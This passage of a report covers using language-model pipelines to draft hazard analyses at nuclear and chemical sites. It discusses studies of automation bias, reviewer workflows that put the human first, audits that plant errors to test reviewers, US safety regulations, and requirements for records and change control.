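The model's capability matters a great deal even in Siddique's own formulas, where draft-then-check does better than person-first once the model's recall reaches about 0.91.

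The 0.88 in the second column also comes from the faulty formula. A merged list that keeps the model's findings can't contain fewer hazards than the model found alone.

The person-first result is also easy to improve. If the model works without seeing the person's list, it no longer loses 30% of its ability to fill the gaps. The score becomes

0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.95,

which equals draft-then-check. If the person accepts 90% of the model's correct suggestions instead of 70%, it rises to 0.98. With a strong model, rejecting good suggestions can thus become a larger problem than failing to search.

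These scores assume that the model does as well on the hazards the person missed as on the others. It may do worse if those hazards are obscure, but it can also do better. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that a system with a low detection rate can still make a laboratory much safer if it detects what people overlook. A model that finds only a third of all hazards would be valuable if that third included the gases that planners forget. A site therefore needs to know which hazards its people and its pipeline each miss, as well as how many.

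### What studies of hazard analysis have measured

Reviewers may have to read a lot of text to check a draft. In Diemert and Weber's early water-heater test, ChatGPT's answers came to 9,404 words, of which about 35% were correct and useful. Diemert and Weber suggest that even a wrong answer can help if it exposes an assumption missing from the system description. But they were looking for errors in every sentence, so the test doesn't show how many errors a busy reviewer would catch.

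They told ChatGPT in the prompt that there were no dangerous events beyond those they had listed. In trials without that sentence, ChatGPT raised others, such as the water in the tank freezing. People can therefore narrow a model's search, just as a model can narrow theirs.

*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of using ChatGPT for an STPA. In the simplest, the researchers asked for the whole analysis at once. In the second, experts prompted each step without examining the previous answer. In the third and most demanding, experts analysed each answer before asking the next question.

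The one-off analysis missed some of the unsafe control actions in published expert analyses, but it also found new ones. Both step-by-step methods found everything in the published analyses and more. The method with expert analysis between steps found the most, but it also took the most time and skill. No group of experts spent the same extra time without ChatGPT, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model.

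A later study, *Clever Hans in the Loop?* (Iyenghar, 2025), shows how easily a reviewer can steer a model towards a known answer. It tested an expert-supervised workflow on a motorised gate, a driverless transport vehicle, a weaving machine and a printing press. The free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-4 Turbo, identified hazards and proposed the required performance level for each safety function. After expert feedback, its levels all matched the published ones.

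The procedure guaranteed this agreement, because the experts compared each answer with the published level and kept prompting until the two matched. Their prompts also supplied much of the analysis. In the first prompt for the weaving machine, they told ChatGPT to focus on crushing between the reed and the temple, two parts of the machine, which was the main hazard it was supposed to identify.

Some follow-up prompts led ChatGPT to replace correct answers with wrong ones. It first gave the correct level, d, for collisions between the transport vehicle and workers, but lowered it to c when asked to reassess the risk with extra safety measures. The same thing happened with a speed limit on the printing press. Experts could recognise these errors by checking the published levels, which would not be available for a new job.

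Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from its questioners. Iyenghar uses the name for models that produce correct-looking answers without solving the problem. It also describes the risk in this workflow that a professional will keep objecting until the model agrees, then mistake the agreement for a second opinion.

### The closest experiments on automation bias

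No published controlled experiment appears to have had safety professionals review hazard lists written by a model. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) describes a similar experiment planned for computer security. Practitioners would judge whether listed threats were real, with or without a model's advice and a diagram of the system. The paper is a registered report, which sets out an experiment before it is run, so it has no results.

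Most of the relevant evidence comes from medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

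Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgment for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that accuracy fell after AI advice in only 0.6% of observations.

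The low figure for lung pathology is partly due to the model's accuracy. The model was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations, and 12 observations met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an erroneous prediction. If those 12 were among the 120, as the definition implies, about one wrong prediction in ten led to harm. With a more accurate model, people receive harmful advice less often, but they don't necessarily get better at recognising it.

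Citations can make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then again after seeing a model's answer and sources. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support the wrong one, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a source did.

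The two groups were based on the physicians' own judgments of the answers, so the 23 questions may also have been harder. Even so, the difference is large enough to take seriously in a hazard pipeline that cites its sources. Explanations don't reliably solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment in which systematically biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

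Two of Siddique's assumptions are loosely comparable with these results. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study adopted correct advice in 64% of the cases where they had been wrong, close to the assumed 70%. They also kept 65% of their own correct answers when the model disagreed, compared with an assumed 70% for hazards that the model didn't list. The second comparison is weaker because a different diagnosis directly contradicts the physician, while a hazard list only omits the hazard.

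People can also give a model too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a study of 227 radiologists whose accuracy didn't improve on average with AI, because they undervalued its output. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians included the right diagnosis in their top three in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with it. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%, so the clinicians didn't use much of the help it could have given.

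*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether the person or the model should go first. It randomly assigned 70 clinicians to consult a customised GPT-4 either from the start or after writing their own assessment. Overall, they scored 85% when the model went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians without AI scored 75%. Clinicians did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps when the model went first, though.

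This result fits the recalculation for strong models, since the model alone scored at least as well as either group, but it doesn't support the person-first arrangement. The trial also showed why the model should not see the person's answer. Although the model was told to analyse the case independently first, its own list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen them.

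These experiments only partly represent a hazard review, because they mostly test whether someone accepts a wrong answer to a question known to have an answer. A professional reading a list of five hazards, however, doesn't know whether a sixth is missing. The medical results are therefore better evidence about wrong entries in a hazard report than about missing ones.

### A first pass without the output

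It is uncertain whether the professional or the pipeline should analyse the job first, and the answer may depend on the model. A site can instead have them work separately, then show the professional both lists of hazards. This prevents the model's list from anchoring the professional's own analysis, while still letting the professional use it afterwards.

Permanently withholding the model's output would make reviewers less accurate when the model is right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's two most likely answers improved people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but brought no significant gain on those it got wrong. People who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers didn't show this imbalance, but on questions the model got right, they scored 25.1 points lower than people who saw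 its answers.

For the nitrogen job, the professional would read the original work plan and list the hazards before opening the pipeline's report. The software could keep the report closed until the professional saves the list, and it should never pass that list to the model before the model has finished its analysis. If this first pass takes 15 minutes, 20 plans a week take five hours. A site without that much time could require the first pass for every job that could kill someone and for a random sample of the rest. Managers should set the time for it in advance and not shorten that time just because the pipeline is fast.

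The software then sorts the hazards by whether the person, the pipeline or both found them. A hazard that only the person found stays in the analysis unless there is evidence against it, and the pipeline's failure to find it doesn't count as evidence.

When people and the pipeline list hazards separately, reviewers can use the overlap between the lists to estimate, by capture-recapture, how many hazards both missed. The hazards that only people found can also go into a feedback loop like REFSafE's, adding information that line-by-line corrections lack.

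### Checking sources and recording rejections

The professional next checks the hazards that only the pipeline found, along with any statement that makes the job look safer. For a statement that the upstream valve seals fully, for example, they should open the source and check that it describes this valve and is still current. Checking only that a source exists could do more harm than good, given Chanda and colleagues' results.

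Links between entries help reviewers find gaps. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* lists the loss of such links among the hazards of its own analysis tool, because without them reviewers can't detect missing coverage or unjustified entries. If each hazard in a work plan links to a job step, ordinary software can list the steps with no linked hazards. Those steps may be harmless, but the list shows reviewers where to check for missing hazards.

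When a reviewer rejects a hazard, the log should contain the evidence and a reason that someone else can verify, such as "a blank isolates the line, checked on site" rather than "not relevant". If the hazard could kill someone, a second person should confirm the rejection. This guards against dismissing good suggestions, which was a major loss in the calculation for strong models.

The log should also record who first raised each hazard. Siddique points out that two FMEA tables can look identical even if people reasoned carefully through one and merely accepted a model's entries in the other. A record of the first pass lets an assessor tell them apart.

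### Asking the crew and stopping the job

The fitters should contribute before anyone shows them the merged list, because they can anchor on it too. An open question such as "What went wrong the last time you worked in this pit?" may bring out facts that aren't in any document, like an upstream valve that never closes fully or a fan that another crew usually borrows. The professional can then go through the list with the fitters and check that they know how each control works. That conversation could catch problems like the missed contamination checks at Oak Ridge.

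Everyone on the job needs the authority to stop work, regardless of who is legally responsible for it. A fitter who hears gas hissing from a closed valve should be able to get everyone out without first proving that the approved analysis was wrong. The safety professional should review the new condition before work resumes. Running the pipeline again may help, but its input will not include the hissing valve unless someone adds it.

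### Planting errors to test attention

If reviewers accept 200 reports without changes, either the pipeline is excellent or the reviewers are not reading carefully. A site can find out which by planting errors in some reports and checking whether reviewers catch them. It can test the pipeline separately by planting hazards in work plans.

To test reviewers, a coordinator might delete the oxygen-deficiency hazard from one report, weaken a control in another and attach an irrelevant source to a third. Reviewers should know that the site plants errors, but not which reports contain them. Reports on completed jobs are safest to use. If the site uses live reports, the software must block authorisation until the coordinator has restored the correct text.

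As in the mammogram experiment, some planted errors should come after a run of correct reports, when reviewers have had time to develop trust. The site should count deletions separately from wrong entries. If reviewers catch most altered controls but few deleted hazards, they are checking the text without looking for what is missing, and the first pass probably needs more time.

The results are useful only if they cover enough cases. A group that catches 14 of 20 planted omissions has a measured detection rate of 70%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Combining results over several months is better than judging individual reviewers on two or three reports.

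If the pipeline misses 5% of hazards and reviewers catch 70% of those omissions, about 1.5% of the hazards will remain undetected. That estimate is probably too low, because the test deletes hazards that the pipeline had found, and the ones it really misses may be harder for people to notice too. The site can make the test more realistic by deleting hazards that resemble those its pipeline has missed.

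## Putting a pipeline into service under safety rules

US safety rules make the employer or contractor responsible for hazard analysis, and using a pipeline doesn't transfer that responsibility. The main rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR). At Department of Energy sites, 10 CFR 851 covers worker safety and 10 CFR 830 covers nuclear safety. OSHA's process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, applies at chemical plants.

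| Rule | Where it applies | Who must do the analysis | What needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 851 | Contractors' work at Department of Energy sites | The contractor, with qualified staff directing the safety programme | The department approves the programme |
| 10 CFR 830 | The department's nuclear facilities in hazard categories 1 to 3 | The contractor responsible for the facility | The department approves the documented safety analysis |
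| 29 CFR 1910.119 | Processes with large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals | A team with engineering and process expertise | The employer must resolve the team's recommendations |

### Job hazards at Department of Energy sites

*Worker Safety and Health Program* (10 CFR 851, 2006) requires contractors to analyse the hazards of routine jobs, review the site's safety experience and consider how ordinary hazards interact with radiological ones. A pipeline could help with all three tasks, but contractors also have to assess workers' exposure through monitoring in the workplace, which a pipeline that only reads documents can't do.

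Qualified safety staff must direct the programme, but the rule doesn't specify who writes the analysis for each job. The department's rule on beryllium, a metal whose dust damages the lungs, is stricter: its *Hazard assessment* section in the Code of Federal Regulations requires a qualified person to manage the assessment and people with enough knowledge and experience to carry it out. A planner who pasted in a model's hazard list without understanding it would probably not meet that standard.

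Under 10 CFR 851, contractors must also involve workers in identifying and controlling hazards, and let them stop work when they discover a serious danger. If the nitrogen pit is on a site the rule covers, asking the fitters about it is part of that legal duty. OSHA's confined-space rule would apply there too, because 10 CFR 851 adopts OSHA's standards for general industry.

The Department of Energy can fine a contractor up to $121,876 for a violation. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so ten days could cost about $1.2 million before any cap. The department can instead cut the contractor's fees. Its *Worker Safety and Health Program* (2005) explains that its contracts required hazard analysis before the rule existed.

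A contractor that is unsure whether its use of a pipeline complies can ask the department's General Counsel for a binding ruling. The ruling protects only the contractor that requested it, and only for reasonable actions based on it. The request has to state the facts, so it should describe exactly what the model and the people do instead of just calling the work "AI-assisted", which could mean anything from formatting a table to writing the whole hazard list.

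### Nuclear facilities

For a nuclear facility, the method of analysis may need approval as well as the result. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Documented safety analysis* requires contractors to get the Department of Energy's approval for their method unless it is on a published list. If people do the analysis by a listed method and a model only drafts text from it, the method is arguably unchanged. That is harder to argue if the model also suggests which hazards to include. The contractor should settle the question with the department before starting, because redoing an analysis could take months.

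The department must also approve a preliminary documented safety analysis for a new facility or a major modification, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Preliminary documented safety analysis*. Idaho National Laboratory used this type of document in its drafting test.

A contractor can still face enforcement action over an approved document. An appendix to 10 CFR 830 in the Code of Federal Regulations allows this only if the supporting information wasn't complete and accurate in all material respects. A missing hazard or an invented cooling system could meet that condition.

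An error can also affect the work itself. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety Basis Requirements* (2011) requires contractors to follow the approved safety basis when they work. If reviewers missed a wrong leak limit like the one in Idaho's draft, staff could follow the document and still operate unsafely. The required annual update is a chance to correct the limit, but a pipeline that uses last year's analysis as a source could repeat the error.

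### Chemical processes and the qualified team

OSHA's process safety rule, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* in the Code of Federal Regulations, is the most specific about who does the analysis. It requires a team with expertise in engineering and process operations, including at least one employee with experience of that particular process and one member who knows the analysis method. HAZOP and FMEA are both accepted methods. A model may help the team but can't fill the role of the experienced employee.

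The rule has no test for whether a team "performed" an analysis that a model drafted. A team clearly has if its members analyse the process themselves and then compare their results with the model's. But an inspector could reasonably ask what the members contributed if they approved 200 drafted rows in an afternoon. The best evidence of their work would be their own notes, dated before anyone opened the model's output.

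Employers must also compile written information about the process before the analysis begins, including the piping and instrumentation diagrams, the construction materials and the design of the relief system. An agent pipeline needs the same information. The materials list, for example, would show that the nitrogen header is ordinary steel.

The hazard analysis must cover past incidents with catastrophic potential, human factors and the consequences if controls fail. Employers must consult employees about it and have a qualified team revalidate it at least every five years. A pipeline could compare the old analysis with current drawings, but the team would still have to look for changes missing from the drawings.

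The process safety rule covers listed chemicals above set quantities, and 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas or certain flammable liquids. Nitrogen isn't listed, so replacing the valve in the pit wouldn't by itself require a process hazard analysis. A site that used its pipeline only where the rule applies could therefore leave out one of its most dangerous jobs.

### Nuclear regulators and software quality

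The US, UK and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint, non-binding principles in September 2024, in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper links the scrutiny an AI system needs to the consequences of its failure and to how autonomous it is. A tool that searches reports for a planner has little autonomy, but missing the only report about nitrogen can still be fatal.

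The Department of Energy's quality assurance order 414.1D, from 2011, counts software for analysing hazards at nuclear facilities as safety software. The department's contractors must keep an inventory of such software, grade it by its importance to safety, and control its versions, testing and suppliers. A model that runs on a supplier's computers is hard to control in this way because the supplier may change it without telling the site. Such directives apply through contracts, so a site should check which edition its contract names.

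Idaho's evaluation plan of March 2026 would include a test of how the department itself responds to a machine-drafted analysis. Sinha Roy and colleagues propose three checks:

1. The project team looks for factual errors, omissions and inconsistent results.
2. Safety analysts who didn't write the approved analysis compare the draft with it.
3. Department staff conduct a mock review, using the criteria for real submissions.

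Under the plan, the case study succeeds if the draft meets the department's criteria. That would be useful evidence, but the team selects the source documents using the approved analysis and advice from the people who wrote it. A team working on a new facility would not have such a complete guide to which documents to give the model. The mock reviewers should also receive some drafts with a hazard deleted, to test whether they notice gaps.

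Sinha Roy and colleagues also recommend studying how the US regulators for aviation, medicines, workplace safety and road vehicles approach AI. They mention the aviation regulator's roadmap for AI safety but don't compare the regulators' requirements. Nuclear developers have a strong reason to want faster documentation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission spent more than 250,000 staff hours reviewing the NuScale design. Faster drafting would do little to reduce the review work if it only produced longer applications.

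### Why qualifying the tool is not enough

Tool qualification means collecting evidence that software is dependable enough for a particular use in safety work. In ISO 26262, the car-industry standard, the amount of evidence depends on whether a fault in the tool could introduce or hide a safety error, and how likely it is that someone, or a later check, would catch the error. The evidence can come from tests, past use or the way the supplier developed the tool.

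This works well when the later check is independent of the tool. A pressure test on a pipe gives the same result whichever program drew the pipe. But the later check on a hazard pipeline is often done by a person who has read the pipeline's output, which can affect what that person notices.

The share of hazards left undetected therefore depends on both the pipeline and its reviewers. The next table compares three invented cases.

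| Pipeline | Misses | Reviewers catch | Hazards still undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, reviewers wary | 5% | 70% | 1.5% |
| Older, reviewers trusting | 5% | 40% | 3.0% |
| Newer, reviewers trusting | 3% | 40% | 1.8% |

In this example, more hazards get through with the newer pipeline than with the older one, because reviewers no longer look as carefully. The newer pipeline would still do better in a test of the software alone. A site should therefore qualify the pipeline and the review procedure together, using planted omissions to estimate *d*. If managers later shorten the reviewers' first pass, they have changed the qualified system, even if the software is the same.

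### What US nuclear plants use now

The AI tools now spreading through US nuclear power plants mainly help staff find and use documents. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) cites an October 2026 IEEE Spectrum report that nearly all of the country's 94 reactors had received an offer that year to use AI in their operations, and that most had accepted.

One of the main tools is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which the California company Atomic Canyon launched in August 2026. Three industry groups helped develop and validate it: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the Electric Power Research Institute and the Nuclear Energy Institute. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that the groups chose Atomic Canyon through a competition.

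World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes NIVA's two assistants. The Knowledge Assistant answers questions from regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports. The Operating Experience Assistant searches past events by meaning as well as keywords. Plants, including some run by Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, tried them for six months before the launch. The answers contain citations that staff can check, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

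For the nitrogen job, the Operating Experience Assistant could do much the same thing as the retrieval agent in HARNESS. Someone would still have to extract the hazards, compare them with the work plan and decide whether the controls would work. Atomic Canyon is also developing a troubleshooting assistant, which could come closer to hazard analysis because finding out why equipment failed involves reasoning about causes.

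Wide adoption shows that plants find the tools useful or promising, but it doesn't measure accuracy. The launch reports don't include recall for the search of past events or the number of plants that use NIVA to plan dangerous work rather than to look up a standard.

Other tools have similar purposes. Nuclearn, another supplier, has more than 65 US partners and helps plants file paperwork and look up how staff solved earlier problems. At Diablo Canyon in California, an earlier Atomic Canyon product was meant to cut document searches from hours to seconds, according to *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power* in Communications of the ACM.

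IEEE Spectrum also reported that people oversee NIVA and Nuclearn's models, which have no contact with plant operations. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, expects people to keep making the operating decisions for a very long time, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report. Keeping models away from plant operations prevents them from opening the wrong valve themselves, but a poor search result can still influence a work plan that people follow.

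### Permitted uses by consequence

A site should set limits for each use of a pipeline, because the same product can be low-risk for one task and dangerous for another. For example, staff can use a search assistant to find the confined-space procedure with little risk, but it would be dangerous for them to conclude that a job has no serious hazards because a search found nothing.

| Use | Possible result of an error | Condition for use |
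|---|---|---|
| Find or format a document | Lost time, or use of an old version | The user opens the current source |
| Suggest incidents and hazards for a job | People overlook a fatal hazard | A safety professional first makes a separate list |
| Draft a facility analysis | The error affects work for years | Qualified people do the analysis and check the draft |
| Judge whether a control is adequate | A crew starts work unprotected | A safety professional confirms it from site evidence |
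| Authorise work or operate equipment | Immediate harm | Don't allow it |

The software can enforce some of these limits, which makes them harder to ignore when a job is late than if they were only written policy. For example, it could block a plan from going for authorisation until a named professional has confirmed the controls for every hazard that could kill.

### Records that outlast the model

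Under OSHA's process safety rule, an employer must keep each process hazard analysis for the life of the process, which may be decades. The supplier will probably have withdrawn the model long before then, so nobody will be able to reproduce its answer by running it again. The site needs to keep:

- the work plan or drawings in the version that the pipeline received;
- the model's name and version, the prompts and the settings;
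- the date of the document collection, the search queries and the retrieved passages;
- the original output, before anyone edited it;
- the reviewers' own hazard lists, their changes and the name of the person who approved the result.

The site should keep the source passages themselves, with the document version and page number, and not just links, because someone may later revise or move the documents.

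Version records also let a site find plans affected by a fault. Suppose the site discovers in June that a model update in March made the pipeline miss stored pressure. It can use the records to list every plan made since the update and stop unfinished jobs until someone has checked their plans. Without them, it would have to recheck every plan or guess which were affected.

Contractors covered by 10 CFR 851 must not conceal or destroy information about possible violations of the rule, so deleting a pipeline's warnings could cause legal trouble. A warning that a required control is missing may count as such information even if it later proves wrong. The reviewer should therefore keep each false warning with a record of why it was wrong. A pipeline with many false alarms will create many of these records, which is another reason to measure its precision.

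### Sensitive documents and outside services

Work plans and drawings can contain trade secrets, security details or legally restricted design information. Even if a site keeps its document collection on its own computers, the pipeline may send parts of it outside. With retrieval-augmented generation, each prompt contains the retrieved passages, so the company hosting the model receives them. An outside embedding service receives the documents it indexes. A web search query can itself reveal details of the job.

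Idaho's plan puts the documents in the laboratory's own area of Microsoft's government cloud. RADIANT-LLM, the assistant for nuclear engineers, can work with documents on a researcher's own computer, according to Texas A&M Engineering's *Accelerating nuclear engineering research with AI* (2026). If the language model also runs locally, passages from those documents can stay on site. But a model small enough for the site's computers may miss more hazards, and the site would have to test it separately.

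Removing sensitive details from a document before sending it to the model can also remove the information needed to identify a hazard. If software deletes locations from the nitrogen plan, it may turn "replace valve in below-ground pit" into "replace valve". The model's input would then contain little to indicate a risk of oxygen deficiency. A site that redacts its documents should test the pipeline on the redacted versions.

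A search assistant could show someone a passage from a document they aren't allowed to open. The search software should check each person's permissions before it retrieves anything, because a model that has received a restricted passage may repeat it in its answer.

### Changes, monitoring and outages

OSHA's management-of-change requirement covers changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. A new language model may not count as any of these, so the requirement may not trigger a review, and the site needs its own change control for the model, prompts, search settings, document collection and review procedure. Each change should have an owner, a reason, a retest and a way to return to the previous version.

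Once the pipeline is in use, the site can count the jobs on which a person found a fatal hazard that the pipeline missed. Suppose there were 10 such jobs out of 250 in one quarter and 20 out of 250 in the next. If nothing had changed, at least 20 of the 30 would still fall in the second quarter by chance about 5% of the time. The increase is worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that the pipeline got worse, because the second quarter may have had more unusual jobs.

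A fall in the count could mean that the pipeline is finding more hazards or that people have stopped looking for them. Planted omissions can help distinguish the two. After every accident or near miss, the site should also check whether the pipeline's report and the reviewers' own lists contained the hazard involved.

The site must decide in advance what happens when the pipeline is unavailable or fails a check. A backup model is useful only if the site has already tested it. Otherwise, people have to do the analysis themselves, and some jobs will have to wait. A professional who reviews 20 plans in 20 hours with the pipeline, but needs three hours for each plan without it, will finish only six in the same time. Managers should postpone the other 14 or bring in more qualified people rather than cut the time for each analysis.

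This fallback also depends on people keeping their skills. IEEE Spectrum describes the nuclear workforce as highly skilled but shrinking. A new planner who has always used a pipeline may never have searched incident reports or built a hazard list alone. Sites could have planners do a few analyses each month without the pipeline, with an experienced colleague checking the results. They would then know before an outage whether their staff can manage without it.
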